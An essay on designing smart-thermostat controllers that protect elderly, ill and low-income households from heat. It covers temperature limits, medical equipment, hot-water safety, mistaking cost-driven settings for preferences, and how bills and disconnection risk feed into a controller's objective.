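A hard limit in model predictive control needs a fallback, such as running at full power, for days when no plan can satisfy it. The method also depends on an accurate model of the house. If the real walls leak more heat than the modelled ones, the room overheats under a plan that looked safe.

A large penalty needs no fallback, but it must exceed the cost of preventing a breach in the leakiest house at the highest electricity price. In a house that leaks twice as much as the example, a penalty of $10 per degree-hour would be enough at prices up to about $60 per kWh. A large penalty is harder for learning software to handle because breaches are rare in training. Training may include too few for the software to learn from, or the software may become so cautious that it keeps the house colder than necessary and raises the couple's bill.

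A safety layer is a separate program that blocks unsafe commands, such as switching off the air conditioner when the room is within half a degree of the limit. It works with any controller, and engineers can test it on its own. But a layer that checks only the current temperature may act too late. Suppose the couple's air conditioner is so worn that it removes only 3.5 kW of heat. When it is 42 °C outside, it can hold the house at 28 °C but no lower. Keeping the house below 26 °C through the afternoon requires cooling the rooms in the morning, before they are warm enough to trigger the layer.

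A sensible design combines them. The controller plans in two stages. It first finds the smallest breach of the temperature limit that the equipment can achieve, then finds the cheapest plan that keeps the breach that small. It therefore never exceeds the limit further to save money, and the planning problem always has a solution. A safety layer on the thermostat, which works without the internet, guards against errors in the plan. The first stage needs some tolerance, because otherwise the controller might run a 10 kW air conditioner at full power all day to avoid a breach of a tenth of a degree, which would cost the couple about $12. None of these methods works if the sensor is stuck at 25 °C, which is another reason to install two sensors.

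### Medical equipment

The controller should have no control over some equipment. An oxygen concentrator, which extracts oxygen from room air for people with lung disease, may run all day and night. One drawing 350 watts uses 8.4 kWh a day and would cost the couple $1.29, including 45 cents during peak hours. Software that minimises the bill would treat that 45 cents as a possible saving. The concentrator also depends on the cooling, because manufacturers commonly rate these machines for rooms no hotter than 32 to 35 °C.

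Home dialysis takes several hours at a time, often overnight. During haemodialysis, part of the patient's blood is in the tubing, so if the power fails, the patient or a carer has to return it by hand or with a short-lived battery. The controller must not start, delay or interrupt a treatment.

Shifting a fridge's electricity use away from peak hours saves far too little to justify any risk to medicine stored inside. Insulin that is not yet in use should stay between 2 and 8 °C. A fridge can stay cold for a while without power, but one that uses 1.2 kWh a day draws only about 0.2 kWh during the four-hour peak, so shifting all of it would save 4 cents.

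The exclusion also has to cover indirect control. Switching off a smart plug, limiting the whole home's power or selling a battery's charge to the grid can each stop a machine that the controller does not control directly. If the home has a battery, the controller should keep enough charge in it to run the medical equipment until help can arrive.

### Hot water

An electric hot-water tank is a good way to shift demand, since it can heat water at noon for an evening shower. But lowering its temperature to save energy can allow Legionella bacteria to grow. They multiply in water between roughly 20 and 45 °C. Above 50 °C they survive but do not multiply, and at 60 °C most die within about half an hour. The bacteria cause a severe pneumonia when people breathe in contaminated droplets, such as those from a shower. Older people and those with lung disease are the most vulnerable.

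A 200-litre tank that loses 1.5 kWh a day at 60 °C in a 26 °C room would lose about 1.1 kWh at 50 °C, saving only about 5 cents a day at the couple's off-peak price. Showers use about the same energy either way, because people mix hotter water with more cold.

A controller should therefore decide when to heat the tank but still bring all the water to 60 °C once a day, including the coolest water at the bottom. A sensor near the top can miss this cooler water. Water at 60 °C can cause a serious burn within seconds, so the tank needs a mixing valve that cools the water before it reaches the tap. After a supply cut, the tank in this example would take about three days to cool to 45 °C. When power returns after a longer cut, the controller should heat the whole tank to 60 °C and tell the residents to wait before they shower.

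### When the controller cannot meet the limit

Sometimes no setting will keep the house below 26 °C, and somebody then needs to find out quickly. A working 10 kW air conditioner should cool the example house by about 2.4 °C an hour from 26 °C. If it has run for half an hour and the temperature has not fallen, the controller can assume a fault. The controller can also predict overheating from the forecast, because a unit that removes 3 kW cannot hold the house more than 12 °C below the outdoor temperature.

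| Room | Time since a total failure at 42 °C | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 26 °C | 0 to 30 minutes | Tell the residents by sound, screen and phone; refuse all grid requests |
| 28 °C | 1 hour 20 minutes | Call the named contact, and keep calling until a person confirms |
| 31 °C | 3 hours 45 minutes | Call emergency services if nobody has confirmed that the residents are safe |

Over half of the people who died in British Columbia lived alone, so the system needs to alert an outside contact as well as show a message on the thermostat. The contact has to agree in advance and be able to reach the house. Cooling the rooms to 22 °C before a forecast power cut would delay the last step to about six hours.

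The warning should tell people to go somewhere cool and should not suggest a fan as a substitute. *Effect of pedestal fan use on serum stress biomarkers in older adults* reports that 18 people who spent eight hours at 36 °C warmed by about 1 °C with or without a fan. *Effects of ceiling fan use on cardiovascular autonomic function* found that ceiling fans gave modest relief at 31 °C. American health officials advise against using fans above 32 °C, which some researchers dispute, mostly for humid heat. *Thermal and Perceptual Responses of Older Adults With Fan Use* found that fans tripled the strain on older people's hearts in very hot, dry air.

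The controller has to refuse grid requests automatically when an air conditioner is failing. A failing unit runs at full power all afternoon, so an aggregator's software may identify that home as the one that could cut its electricity use the most. If the power fails, the thermostat shuts down too. A backup battery and a mobile connection would let it send a final message. Without them, the service operator should treat lost contact with a vulnerable home during a heatwave as an alarm.

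### Where to draw the line

The argument for a strict limit is that the laboratory studies left out the people most at risk. Health Canada itself says that 26 °C may not protect people with severe frailty or several illnesses. But a strict limit costs money, and a shortage of money also harms health. A couple who skip medicine to pay for cooling are no safer. Riva, Kingunza Makasi and colleagues (2023), in *Energy poverty*, found that Canadians in homes that spent an unusually high share of income on energy had 1.48 times the odds of rating their health as fair or poor. The survey covered one point in time and did not measure indoor temperatures, so it cannot show that the bills caused the poor health.

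For the example house, holding a steady temperature with 42 °C outside all day would cost:

| Limit | Electricity per day | Cost per day | Share of daily income | Cost in a house that leaks twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 °C | 36 kWh | $5.52 | 8.4% | $11.04 |
| 26 °C | 32 kWh | $4.91 | 7.5% | $9.81 |
| 28 °C | 28 kWh | $4.29 | 6.5% | $8.59 |

These totals are overestimates because real days cool off at night. At 36.2 °C, the average temperature in Phoenix in the summer of 2024, holding 26 °C would cost about $3.13 a day. The difference between the rows stays the same as long as the air conditioner has to run in each case. Each degree of extra cooling costs 31 cents a day, or about $37 over 120 hot days, and twice that in the leaky house. Lowering the night limit by one degree adds only about 9 cents a night because electricity is cheaper then.

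The limit also rules out switching off the cooling through the evening peak, which saved $1.18 a day. Cooling the house to 22 °C before four o'clock recovers about 50 cents of that without going above 26 °C.

Cooling to 26 °C rather than 28 °C costs the couple about $74 a summer, or 0.3% of their annual income. Nobody knows how much illness that prevents in people used to desert heat, and the Taiwanese results suggest that most of the risk lies nearer 30 °C. The lower limit still seems worth the money as a default for people over 60, because the cost is small compared with the possible harm. In the leaky house, the same two degrees cost $147, and insulation or a bill discount would be better than a higher limit.

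## Inferring needs from the behaviour of people who are saving money

Health research can set the outer limits on temperature, but within them a controller still has to estimate what temperature the residents want. Many smart thermostats learn this from the residents' adjustments. If somebody raises the cooling setting from 25 to 28 °C every afternoon, the software treats 28 °C as the afternoon preference and starts to set it automatically. This works for people who can afford the temperature they like. When people are short of money, their settings also depend on the bill, and the software may treat a setting chosen to save money as the temperature they prefer.

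### What a thermostat record leaves out

Many people who own an air conditioner use it less to save money. *Heat Wave Beliefs and Behaviors in Southern Spain* found that 34.9% of the owners surveyed limited their use on hot days because of the cost, and 5.5% had stopped using it completely. People with lower incomes were more likely to cut back. *Awareness, Risk Perception, and Protective Behaviors for Extreme Heat and Climate Change*, a New York survey, found that 15% used their air conditioner less than half the time in very hot weather, mainly because of the electricity bill and a desire to conserve. A thermostat would record the same settings for these people as for someone who enjoys the heat.

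A single override is just as ambiguous. The review *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (2026) lists several possible causes: a bad prediction by the software, a compromise between family members, care for someone who is ill, or a schedule the household cannot afford. Low energy use can mean an efficient home or a dangerously cold one. The review also describes families who use little energy in a badly insulated house, then turn the heating up once it has been improved. These families are warm for the first time in years, though an engineer might see the extra heating as wasted savings.

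People also change their settings for reasons unrelated to comfort or money. In January 2019, a fire at a Michigan gas facility threatened supplies during extreme cold, and the state sent a phone alert asking households to turn their thermostats down to 65 °F (18 °C). *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency* (Brewer and Crozier, 2025) compared ecobee thermostats in Michigan and four nearby states and found that Michigan households lowered their settings by 1.1 °F on average. The effect mostly faded after the emergency. But the paper cites another study in which nine-month limits on energy use reduced consumption for up to nine years, so a household's data can reflect past pressure to save energy long after that pressure has ended.

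Sometimes a home is too hot because of the building or its equipment, not because residents are saving money. *Indoor Thermal Environments, Cooling Access, and Energy Burden in New Orleans, LA* could not determine whether homes were warm at night because of weak air conditioners or because residents had switched them off, since it had no data on when they ran. A smart thermostat has that information. If a room is at 30 °C after the air conditioner has run all afternoon, the equipment or the building is at fault. If the air conditioner has been off, someone may be saving money. *Energy Poverty as a Structural Trap* (2026) presents a theoretical model that includes homes so inefficient that no level of income would make them comfortable.

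### Homes that wait longest to start cooling

Cong, Nock and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling hidden energy poverty using the energy equity gap*, looked for energy-limiting behaviour, in which people save money by using less energy than they need for comfort or health. They had hourly electricity readings from a large Arizona utility and a survey of its customers' incomes and homes.

One study fitted a U-shaped curve to each household's daily electricity use against average outdoor temperature over a year, adjusting for price plan, holidays, day of the week and month. It took the temperature at the curve's lowest point, which it called the inflection temperature, as the point at which the household starts cooling. A household with a high inflection temperature starts cooling later in the year.

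They then found the median inflection temperature in each of eight income groups. The poorest group had the highest median in all four years of data, and the richest had the lowest. They call the difference between these two medians the energy equity gap, and it ranged from 4.7 to 7.5 °F (2.6 to 4.2 °C).

To classify individual homes, they used the richest group's median inflection temperature as the ideal. A household was energy insecure if its inflection temperature was more than two gaps above this ideal, and energy poor if it was above 78 °F (25.6 °C). Among 4,577 households in 2015–16, they found 86 energy-poor and 214 energy-insecure homes. By comparison, 141 homes met the usual criterion, an energy burden of at least 10%. Those 141 included only three of the energy-poor homes and six of the energy-insecure ones.

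The overlap is so small because households with a high energy burden mostly pay for cooling and cut back on other things, such as food, while this method identifies households that endure the heat.

This method assumes that comfort preferences and needs do not vary with income, which may be wrong. About half of the high-temperature homes that the burden measure missed had incomes of $35,000 or more. Some may have had high rents, but others may prefer warmth. Cong and colleagues also found that inflection temperatures differed between age groups, and they acknowledge that older people may prefer warmer rooms. *Thermostat wars*, a study of how households negotiate temperature, describes comfort as partly dependent on habit and expectation. *Why do you keep your house so cold* (2024), a report on research by Gruda and Hanges, links adults' thermostat settings to the temperature of their childhood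 homes. If poor children grow up in colder houses, poverty could shape the temperatures they prefer as adults.

Differences between buildings can also create a gap. If sunshine, people and appliances add 1 kW of heat to the example house and the thermostat is set to 26 °C, the house needs cooling only when it is warmer than 22 °C outdoors, because below that the extra heat leaks out. A house that leaks heat twice as fast needs cooling only above 24 °C. Two households with identical settings would therefore start cooling at outdoor temperatures 2 °C apart, which is most of the smallest gap that Cong and colleagues found. They had no data on insulation, and the poorer households in their sample more often lived in older homes.

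Evidence from Britain is more direct, because it follows the same homes as prices changed. *Settling for colder homes as energy prices rise* (Hanmer and Zapata-Webborn, 2023) compares the heating settings that 4,202 households reported between 2019 and 2021 with those they reported in early 2023. Typical energy bills had risen by 86% in the year before the second survey. The average setting fell from 20.2 to 19.2 °C, and the share of homes set below 18 °C rose from 6.7% to 15.2%. People's preferred temperatures probably did not change that much in so short a time. Some households may have responded to public appeals to save energy, but cost more likely explains most of the change.

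### How large the error can be

Cong and colleagues assume that people differ in their budgets but not in their tastes. Learning thermostats are typically designed as if the reverse were true.

The size of the resulting error follows from a simple model. Suppose each household chooses the indoor temperature that minimises

weight × (temperature − ideal)² + m × cost of cooling

The number m is how much a dollar matters to the household. In the example house, each degree of extra warmth saves about 31 cents a day when it is 42 °C outside. The household lets the rooms warm up until a little more discomfort outweighs the saving, which happens at

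chosen temperature = ideal + m × (saving per degree ÷ (2 × weight))

With a weight of about 15 cents per squared degree per day, the part in brackets comes to 1 °C. The retired couple and their better-off neighbours, who live in an identical house, would both ideally have 24 °C. The neighbours, for whom m is 1, choose 25 °C, while the couple, for whom a dollar matters four times as much, choose 28 °C. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, as economists often assume, the neighbours would have about $96,000 a year.

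A thermostat designed for equal budgets sets m to 1 for everyone and subtracts one degree from each choice. Its estimate of the neighbours' ideal, 24 °C, is correct, but its estimate for the couple, 27 °C, is three degrees too high, even though the values used for the price, the house and the weight are exact. In a house that leaks heat twice as fast, the error would be six degrees. Real people would probably turn on the cooling before it got that hot, because discomfort in great heat rises faster than this formula allows.

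The error would also deprive the couple of most of the benefit of a discount. If the price of electricity halved, they would choose 26 °C, but the thermostat would move only to 27.5 °C because it has learned too warm an ideal for them. A well-meaning designer could make things worse by setting m to 4 for the couple while keeping the learned ideal of 27 °C. At full price, the thermostat would then choose 31 °C, because it would count their lack of money twice.

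In principle the software could correct itself by watching the same home at different electricity prices. If the couple choose 28 °C at full price and 26 °C at half price, a straight-line extrapolation gives 24 °C for free electricity. But this works only if nothing else changes and people notice the price and respond promptly.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. This makes it a natural method for a thermostat that has months of records but no stated objective.

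Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two basic problems with inferring rewards from behaviour. Different rewards can produce the same behaviour, so the records alone cannot identify the right one. The method also needs a model of how people turn their wants into actions, and any such model will be partly wrong. Assuming that everyone has the same budget is one way to get this model wrong.

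Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour is compatible with any reward if nothing is known about how the person makes decisions. They argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, because the simplest explanations include absurd ones, such as a person who wants nothing at all, or who wants the opposite of what we would suppose and always acts against that wish. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about people that it cannot get from observation. For a home thermostat, one such assumption might be that a person who struggles to pay the bill would probably like the house cooler than they keep it in summer.

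*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when software is wrong about which options a person had. In one example, a shopper notices only the expensive, brightly wrapped peanuts and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper pack infers that the shopper likes bright wrapping and high prices. Similarly, a thermostat that assumes the couple could afford 24 °C infers that they rejected it. In simulations, most such mistakes did little harm, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of the person's true preferences.

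*Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cofler, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest application of the method to home electricity use so far. It uses Italian smart-meter readings from May to July in 2021, 2022 and 2023, before, during and after the peak of the energy crisis. The summer of 2022 was also unusually hot. The study groups households into 11 clusters of 3,098 to 24,088 users, based on their electricity use, the weather, air conditioning, bills and features of the local area such as income and the age of buildings.

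The researchers then trained two neural networks for each of four clusters, one to produce imitation consumption records and the other to tell them from real ones. They extracted the reward from the second network and used it to estimate how strongly each cluster's electricity use responded to heat.

| Cluster | Estimated share with air conditioning | Response to heat compared with 2021 |
|---|---|---|
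| High consumption | 61.8% | Much weaker in 2022, and still weaker in 2023 |
| Urban, intermediate consumption | 52.5% | Stronger in 2022, then back to about the 2021 level |
| Rural, low consumption | 16.1% | Somewhat stronger in 2022, and stronger again in 2023 |
| Urban, low consumption | 25.6% | Little lasting change |

Average power use in the high-consumption cluster fell from 0.337 kW in 2021 to 0.285 kW in 2023, so the crisis may have changed habits permanently. Households in that cluster that used most electricity in the afternoon cut back more during the heat of 2022 than those that used most in the evening.

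Cofler and colleagues suggest that tight budgets may have left households in the urban low-consumption cluster little room to respond to the heat. But households that do not mind the heat would respond just as little. The income figures cover whole neighbourhoods, so they cannot show which explanation applies to a given home. The researchers estimated air-conditioner ownership from the 2021 readings only, because a household saving money during the crisis would look as if it had no air conditioner.

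Cofler and colleagues warn that many rewards fit the same behaviour and that the rewards they infer do not directly measure what households prefer. They therefore rely on comparisons between clusters and years. That is reasonable for research on energy policy, but controlling a thermostat requires knowing whether the couple's ideal is 24 or 27 °C, which these comparisons do not show.

### Better evidence about what people want

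The simplest remedy is to ask occupants a question that takes the bill out of consideration, such as "If cooling cost the same at every temperature, what would you choose?" Without this condition, their answers can reflect efforts to save money, just as their behaviour does. *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* tunes a controller using occupants' preferences between results, and a person worried about money will prefer the cheaper day.

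Asking households whether they can afford heating also identifies those who keep it low better than looking at their spending does. In Hanmer and Zapata-Webborn's British sample, the 276 households who said they could not keep their living room comfortably warm because of the cost had an average thermostat setting of 18.2 °C, and 34% of them set it below 18 °C. The 401 households who spent more than 10% of their income on energy averaged 19.2 °C, about the same as everybody else. The comparison is a little circular, since the first group had already said they were cold, but it took only a couple of questions to find them. Some people are ashamed to say they are struggling, though, and others are so used to the temperature at home that they no longer know what they would choose.

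Another remedy is to use better-off neighbours as a reference, as Cong and colleagues did. The household does not have to answer any questions, but the neighbours may be younger, healthier or used to a different climate. Larger reference databases have gaps too. *OccuReward* (2026) built comfort profiles by age and sex, but not income, from 13,440 records. Only 298 of these came from women aged 65 to 95, and there was no separate profile for older men. The older women were comfortable at about 21 to 24 °C and young men at about 24 to 28 °C, so an estimate based on the wrong age group could be off by several degrees. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) followed people for four weeks with wearable sensors and found no evidence that grouping people with similar preferences improved predictions of what they wanted.

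A more promising approach is to treat a saved setting as a limit on cost rather than a preferred temperature. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) explains a related method, inverse constraint learning, which assumes that the person's goal is known and infers the limit they are obeying. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) goes further and separates the limits that a whole group shares from the preferences of its members. A thermostat would need a comfort goal from another source, such as residents' answers to questions, before it could infer a spending limit from a 28 °C setting.

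In the example house, holding 28 °C through a day when it is a steady 42 °C outside costs $4.29. For the same money, a controller could keep the house at or below 26.4 °C all day by cooling it to 22.4 °C just before the expensive hours and then letting it warm up. This requires a working air conditioner and a rate with cheap hours. The couple may not enjoy 22.4 °C in the afternoon, so the controller should offer the plan and not impose it.

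| Method | Conclusion about the couple, who set 28 °C | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from settings, assume equal budgets | They prefer 27 °C | Mistakes saving for taste |
| Ask them, leaving cost aside | They prefer 24 °C | Pride, habit, and who answers |
| Copy the better-off neighbours | They would choose 25 °C with more money | Neighbours may have different needs |
| Treat the setting as a spending limit | They can spend $4.29 a day | Needs a separate comfort goal |

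I would start by asking people what they need, then use their spending limit to decide how to provide it. I would fall back on their neighbours' choice only for people who do not reply.

### Finding the households that need protection

A person's preferred temperature does not show whether heat could kill them. An aggregator or utility also needs to know which homes to leave alone, but each sign of need misses many people.

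Income is an unreliable sign of need. According to the EIA, about a third of the 17.55 million American households that kept their homes at an unhealthy temperature in 2024 had incomes of $60,000 or more. Payment trouble is an especially poor indicator for older people. About 6.3 million households headed by someone aged 60 or over kept an unhealthy temperature, but only 3.2 million households in that age group received a disconnection notice, so at least 3.1 million kept an unhealthy temperature without receiving one. Enrolment in bill assistance is no better. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Coping Under Strain* reports that the main federal programme, LIHEAP, reaches only about one in five eligible households in a typical year.

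Medical registers record specific needs that a thermostat could not infer. Many utilities keep a list of customers who rely on medical equipment or whose illness makes heat or cold dangerous, often after a doctor has signed a form. Britain's Priority Services Register also accepts people because of age or disability. In *Keeping Cool*, a survey of Australians with multiple sclerosis, only 10.3% of respondents coped well with heat. Yet respondents turned on their air conditioners at an average outdoor temperature of 29.9 °C, which gives little indication of a medical need, and 9.6% could not afford an air conditioner.

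A register only covers people who know about it, qualify and apply, and those most at risk may be the least able to do so. Schizophrenia was one of the biggest risk factors in the British Columbia heatwave, and someone with severe symptoms may never apply.

Since each sign misses different people, a system should protect a household that shows any one of them. If Cong and colleagues' utility had exempted only homes that met both the cooling measure and the energy burden measure, it would have exempted nine. Accepting either measure would have covered 432, or 9.4% of the sample. *Redefining fuel poverty* (2026) makes a similar argument for official definitions, because accepting either of two conditions probably includes poor households whose bills are low. The broader rule will include some well-off people who like warm rooms, but exempting them from a demand-response event has very little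 effect on the grid.

Collecting these signs in one place creates a privacy risk. Electricity records can show when people sleep, when they go out and whether they run a medical device at night. A landlord or debt collector could misuse a label such as "poor and ill". Inference should run on the thermostat, which should send out only an instruction such as "do not raise this home above 26 °C". Residents should be able to see, correct and delete what is inferred about them. The utility should keep this information out of the models that predict who will fall into debt, or people will have a reason to hide their need.

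Protection by default avoids much of this. The company would give every home the health limits from the start and residents could loosen them, so nobody would have to prove that they are poor or ill. A healthy, well-off person can fix a default that is too strict by pressing a button, but a frail person may not notice in time that a default is too loose. Registers would still be useful for stricter limits, priority repairs and emergency calls, which a company cannot offer to everyone.

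### Food before cooling

This can sound like software second-guessing poor people, when well-off people can sit in a hot room without having to explain why. A family may decide to put up with a warmer house so that it can eat better, and it may be right, since it knows its own budget, health and tolerance for heat better than a thermostat company does. Among American homes with incomes of $15,000 to $29,999, 40% cut back on food or medicine to pay for energy in 2024, while 22% kept their home at an unhealthy temperature. Software that overrode the couple's 28 °C setting and cooled the house to 26 °C would add about 62 cents a day to their bill, and that money might come out of the food budget.

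I think this objection is correct about who should control the thermostat. If the couple set it to 28 °C, the controller should hold 28 °C. But their choice shows that they put food before cooling on their present income, not that they dislike cooling or would refuse it if it were cheaper. The controller should follow the setting now without assuming that they will still want it after a discount, a pension increase or a diagnosis of heart disease.

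Some evidence suggests that choices like these change when households receive help. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy found that among households with a disconnection notice in 2020, about 60% of those without federal aid both endured unsafe temperatures and cut back on basic needs, compared with about 35% of those with aid. The difference shrank to about two percentage points in the researchers' statistical model, and the data cannot show that the aid caused it.

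Software can also change what people want. If a thermostat keeps the house at 28 °C for several summers, the couple may get used to it and later say that they like it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that a system judged only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences could succeed by shaping them. The family may also not have chosen the setting together. The person who holds the account often controls the app, while a grandmother in the back bedroom endures the heat.

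The health limits on price signals and grid requests should stay in force even when the system respects the family's choice of a warmer home. A household that accepts 28 °C to pay for food has not agreed to 30 °C so that an aggregator can sell the reduction in demand. The couple loses little from this protection beyond any payment they give up.

When the residents choose a temperature above the health limit, the controller can tell them once about the risk, the cost of a cooler setting and where to apply for help with the bill. It should then leave them alone unless the rooms approach 31 °C, when it should start the same alarm calls as for a failed air conditioner.

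## Counting the bill, the debt and the risk of losing supply

A controller can keep every room below 26 °C all summer and still leave the couple without cooling in the autumn. They receive the bill for July's electricity in August, and if they cannot pay it, the utility may cut off their supply weeks after the heat that caused the debt. A 24-hour planning horizon does not cover these later effects, so the controller's objective has to account for the debt in some other way.

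### From a hot day to a disconnection

Barreca, Park and Stainier (2022), in *High temperatures and electricity disconnections for low-income homes in California*, measured this delay using the electricity use and disconnection records of 300,000 low-income homes from 2012 to 2017. Each additional day with a maximum of 95 °F (35 °C) raised electricity expenses by 1.6% in the current billing period and raised the relative risk of disconnection by 1.2% between 51 and 75 days later. If 1,000 of 100,000 homes would otherwise have lost supply in that window, one more such day would raise the number to 1,012. They estimate that the average risk would be 12% higher if today's weather resembled that projected for 2080–2099.

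The average summer bill in these homes was $101.66, according to UCLA's *Low-income households more likely to have power disconnected after hot summers*. Each day of at least 95 °F added $1.60 and each day above 100 °F added $2.92, so a hot spell could add $20 to $30 to a bill. Disconnections come later because customers receive overdue notices two to three months after the heat. Barreca told Axios' *Study* (2022) that people who have never been poor might think these amounts trivial.

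These results may not carry over exactly to the example house. The study covers Southern California, where many low-income homes have no air conditioner, while in a desert city almost every summer day passes 95 °F. Hot weather may also reduce people's wages or make them ill, so the electricity bill may not cause all of the added risk.

Some households seem to accept debt to stay comfortable. Graff found that American homes with more children were less likely to be kept at an unhealthy temperature but more likely to receive a disconnection notice. People who rely on an electronic medical device were also more likely to receive a notice, although a power cut would harm them most.

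### Forecasting the bill and carrying the debt

The first step is to forecast the whole bill, because the couple pay for the refrigerator and the lights from the same account. Suppose everything except cooling costs $40 a month and the couple can set aside $120, which is 6% of their monthly income. With an average outdoor temperature of 36.2 °C, a 30-day month would look like this:

| Indoor temperature | Cooling | Whole bill | Unpaid |
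|---|---|---|---|
| 26 °C | $94 | $134 | $14 |
| 27.5 °C | $80 | $120 | $0 |
| 28 °C | $75 | $115 | $0 |

The forecast is a little low because the hottest hours are also the most expensive. Running the house 2 °C warmer saves 0.083 × 2 = 0.167 kW, or 120 kWh over 720 hours, which is about $18.

The second step is to make the account balance part of the controller's state, meaning the information that it carries forward from one decision to the next. The indoor temperature is already part of the state. The balance follows a simple rule:

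debt at the end of the month = debt at the start + bill − payment

Without this, the controller treats a dollar spent in July the same whether the couple are up to date or one missed payment from losing their supply, and it can't identify when a debt is temporary. At 26 °C the couple fall behind by $14 a month, or $56 over four hot months. In a month with little heating or cooling, their bill might be $50, and the remaining $70 of their budget would clear the debt. The couple can afford 26 °C over the year but not in July. A billing plan that spreads the annual cost evenly over 12 months would fix this without changing the thermostat setting.

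*Optimal Energy Rationing for Prepaid Electricity Customers* (2023) takes a similar approach for homes with prepayment meters. It treats the credit on the meter as a measure of the energy still available, like the charge in a battery. This works well because a prepaid home can lose its supply as soon as the credit runs out, without the warning that utilities must give other customers.

If a designer managed dollars the way Shi and Jones manage their allowance of degree-hours, the running account would go into deficit during a heatwave, and the controller would let the rooms warm up before the heatwave ended. If the household can pay later, the controller should wait for milder weather to make up the deficit.

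The controller needs to know what the couple owe, but its forecast of whether they can pay should stay in the home.

### Counting the heat after a disconnection

The third step is to count the exposure that a loss of supply would cause. Without cooling, the example house would warm from 26 °C to about the outdoor average within two days.

| Case, with an outdoor average of 36.2 °C | Degree-hours above 26 °C | Degree-hours above 31 °C |
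|---|---|---|
| 28 °C for 30 days | 1,440 | 0 |
| No supply for 3 days | 630 | 290 |
| No supply for 7 days | 1,610 | 790 |

A disconnection can last for days, weeks or longer if the customer cannot find the money, according to *Electric Utility Disconnections*, a report on American shut-off rules. California regulators have shortened some disconnections by requiring the large utilities to reconnect customers who are disconnected for the first time and enrol in a payment plan, under CPUC's *Decision Addressing Requirements of Senate Bill 1142 and Extreme Heat Disconnections Protections*.

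The controller then has to multiply the exposure by the chance of a disconnection. In 2024, utilities sent 94.9 million final notices for electricity and carried out 13.4 million disconnections, according to Initiative for Energy Justice's *New Data Shows Utilities Carried Out 15.1 Million Shutoffs in 2024*, which summarises EIA's *2024 Residential Utility Disconnections Report* (2026). That is about 0.8 disconnections a month for every 100 American homes, or one for every seven final notices.

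Suppose the couple's risk of losing supply is 3% a month, well above average. If the risk rises in proportion to the bill, the $18 cost of the cooler setting is equivalent to about 11 of the hot days in the Californian study and raises the risk by about 14%, from 3% to 3.4%. The expected extra exposure from a week-long cut is then about 7 degree-hours above 26 °C, compared with the 1,440 degree-hours that saving the $18 would add.

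By this measure the couple should keep cooling to 26 °C. The result is less clear if only severe heat counts, because keeping the house at 28 °C adds no degree-hours above 31 °C, while the small added risk of disconnection from cooling to 26 °C adds about 3. If, as a compromise, each degree-hour above 31 °C counted ten times, the warmer setting would be better only if the $18 raised the chance of a week-long cut by at least 17 percentage points. That is unlikely for a household with a clean payment record, but possible for one that has a final notice and is exactly $18 short.

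Degree-hours also don't capture other harms from a disconnection, such as spoiled food, insulin that gets too warm and a reconnection fee. For someone on an oxygen concentrator, any loss of supply should count as a breach of a hard limit.

### What a dollar is worth to the couple

Economists often weight money by income because an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. They call this the diminishing marginal utility of income. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, gives this formula for a group's weight:

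weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

Incomes are first adjusted for household size. The exponent determines how fast the value of a dollar falls as income rises, and estimates of it differ. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) uses 1.0 to compare present and future benefits, and cites other estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. The US budget office chose 1.4 in 2023 guidance that the government revoked in 2025.

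In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, Hammitt (2026) argues that data cannot settle the exponent. People's choices show which of two outcomes they prefer, but not by how much. Researchers try to estimate how much with happiness surveys, for example, but then they have to assume that everyone uses the 0-to-10 scale in the same way. Hammitt concludes that someone has to choose the weights by judgement. He also expects the weights to be smaller for older people at the same income, partly because they have fewer years left to live. That would give the retired couple less weight, even though their age is one reason to protect them from heat.

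The uncertainty can decide whether the air conditioner runs. The couple's better-off neighbours, with the same house and $96,000 a year, have four times their income. Suppose the controller has a linear penalty of 5 cents per degree-hour and counts the couple's dollars more heavily than the neighbours':

| Exponent | Value of the couple's dollar | Penalty needed to cool at the off-peak price | Result at 5 cents |
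|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 1.0 cent | Cools off-peak |
| 1.0 | 4 | 4.0 cents | Cools off-peak |
| 1.3 | 6.1 | 6.1 cents | Off all day |
| 1.5 | 8 | 8.0 cents | Off all day |

HM Treasury uses both 1.0 and 1.3, for different purposes, and in this house the choice between them determines whether the cooling stays on.

A heavier weight on the bill makes a poor home hotter, so income weights are more useful for choices between households, such as who should bear a cost. *Social Equity Based Optimal Power Flow Framework to Hedge Against Price Events* (2024) applies a similar idea to the grid. It multiplies the benefit each community gets from electricity by a score that is higher where energy burdens are high and socioeconomic status is low. The score multiplies the benefit, not the bill, so poorer areas get more power. But an area's average can miss a poor household on a rich street.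 HM Treasury requires analysts to show results with and without weights, and an aggregator could do the same.

### A weighted sum, a spending cap or a ranked order

A weighted sum can include the bill, the debt and the risk of disconnection, but the total can be good even if the household loses power. Marathe and Roald (2024), in *Energy Management for Prepaid Customers*, simulated a month of electricity use with data from one household. Their tool gives each appliance a priority weight, and a refrigerator's weight is four times a washing machine's. When the day's share of the credit runs low, it prompts the resident to switch off the less important appliances. It needs only an estimate of each appliance's average daily use, so it could run on the display that many prepaid homes already have.

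In one of the three test months, a household that used electricity freely lost its supply for 17 days when its credit covered 70% of its needs, and for five days when it covered 90%. When the tool was given a poor forecast, made by shuffling the order of the days, it scored 80.6% with 90% credit. Free use scored 85.3%, even though it left the home without power for five days. The score adds up the hours when each appliance had power, so scattered missing hours lower it as much as consecutive ones.

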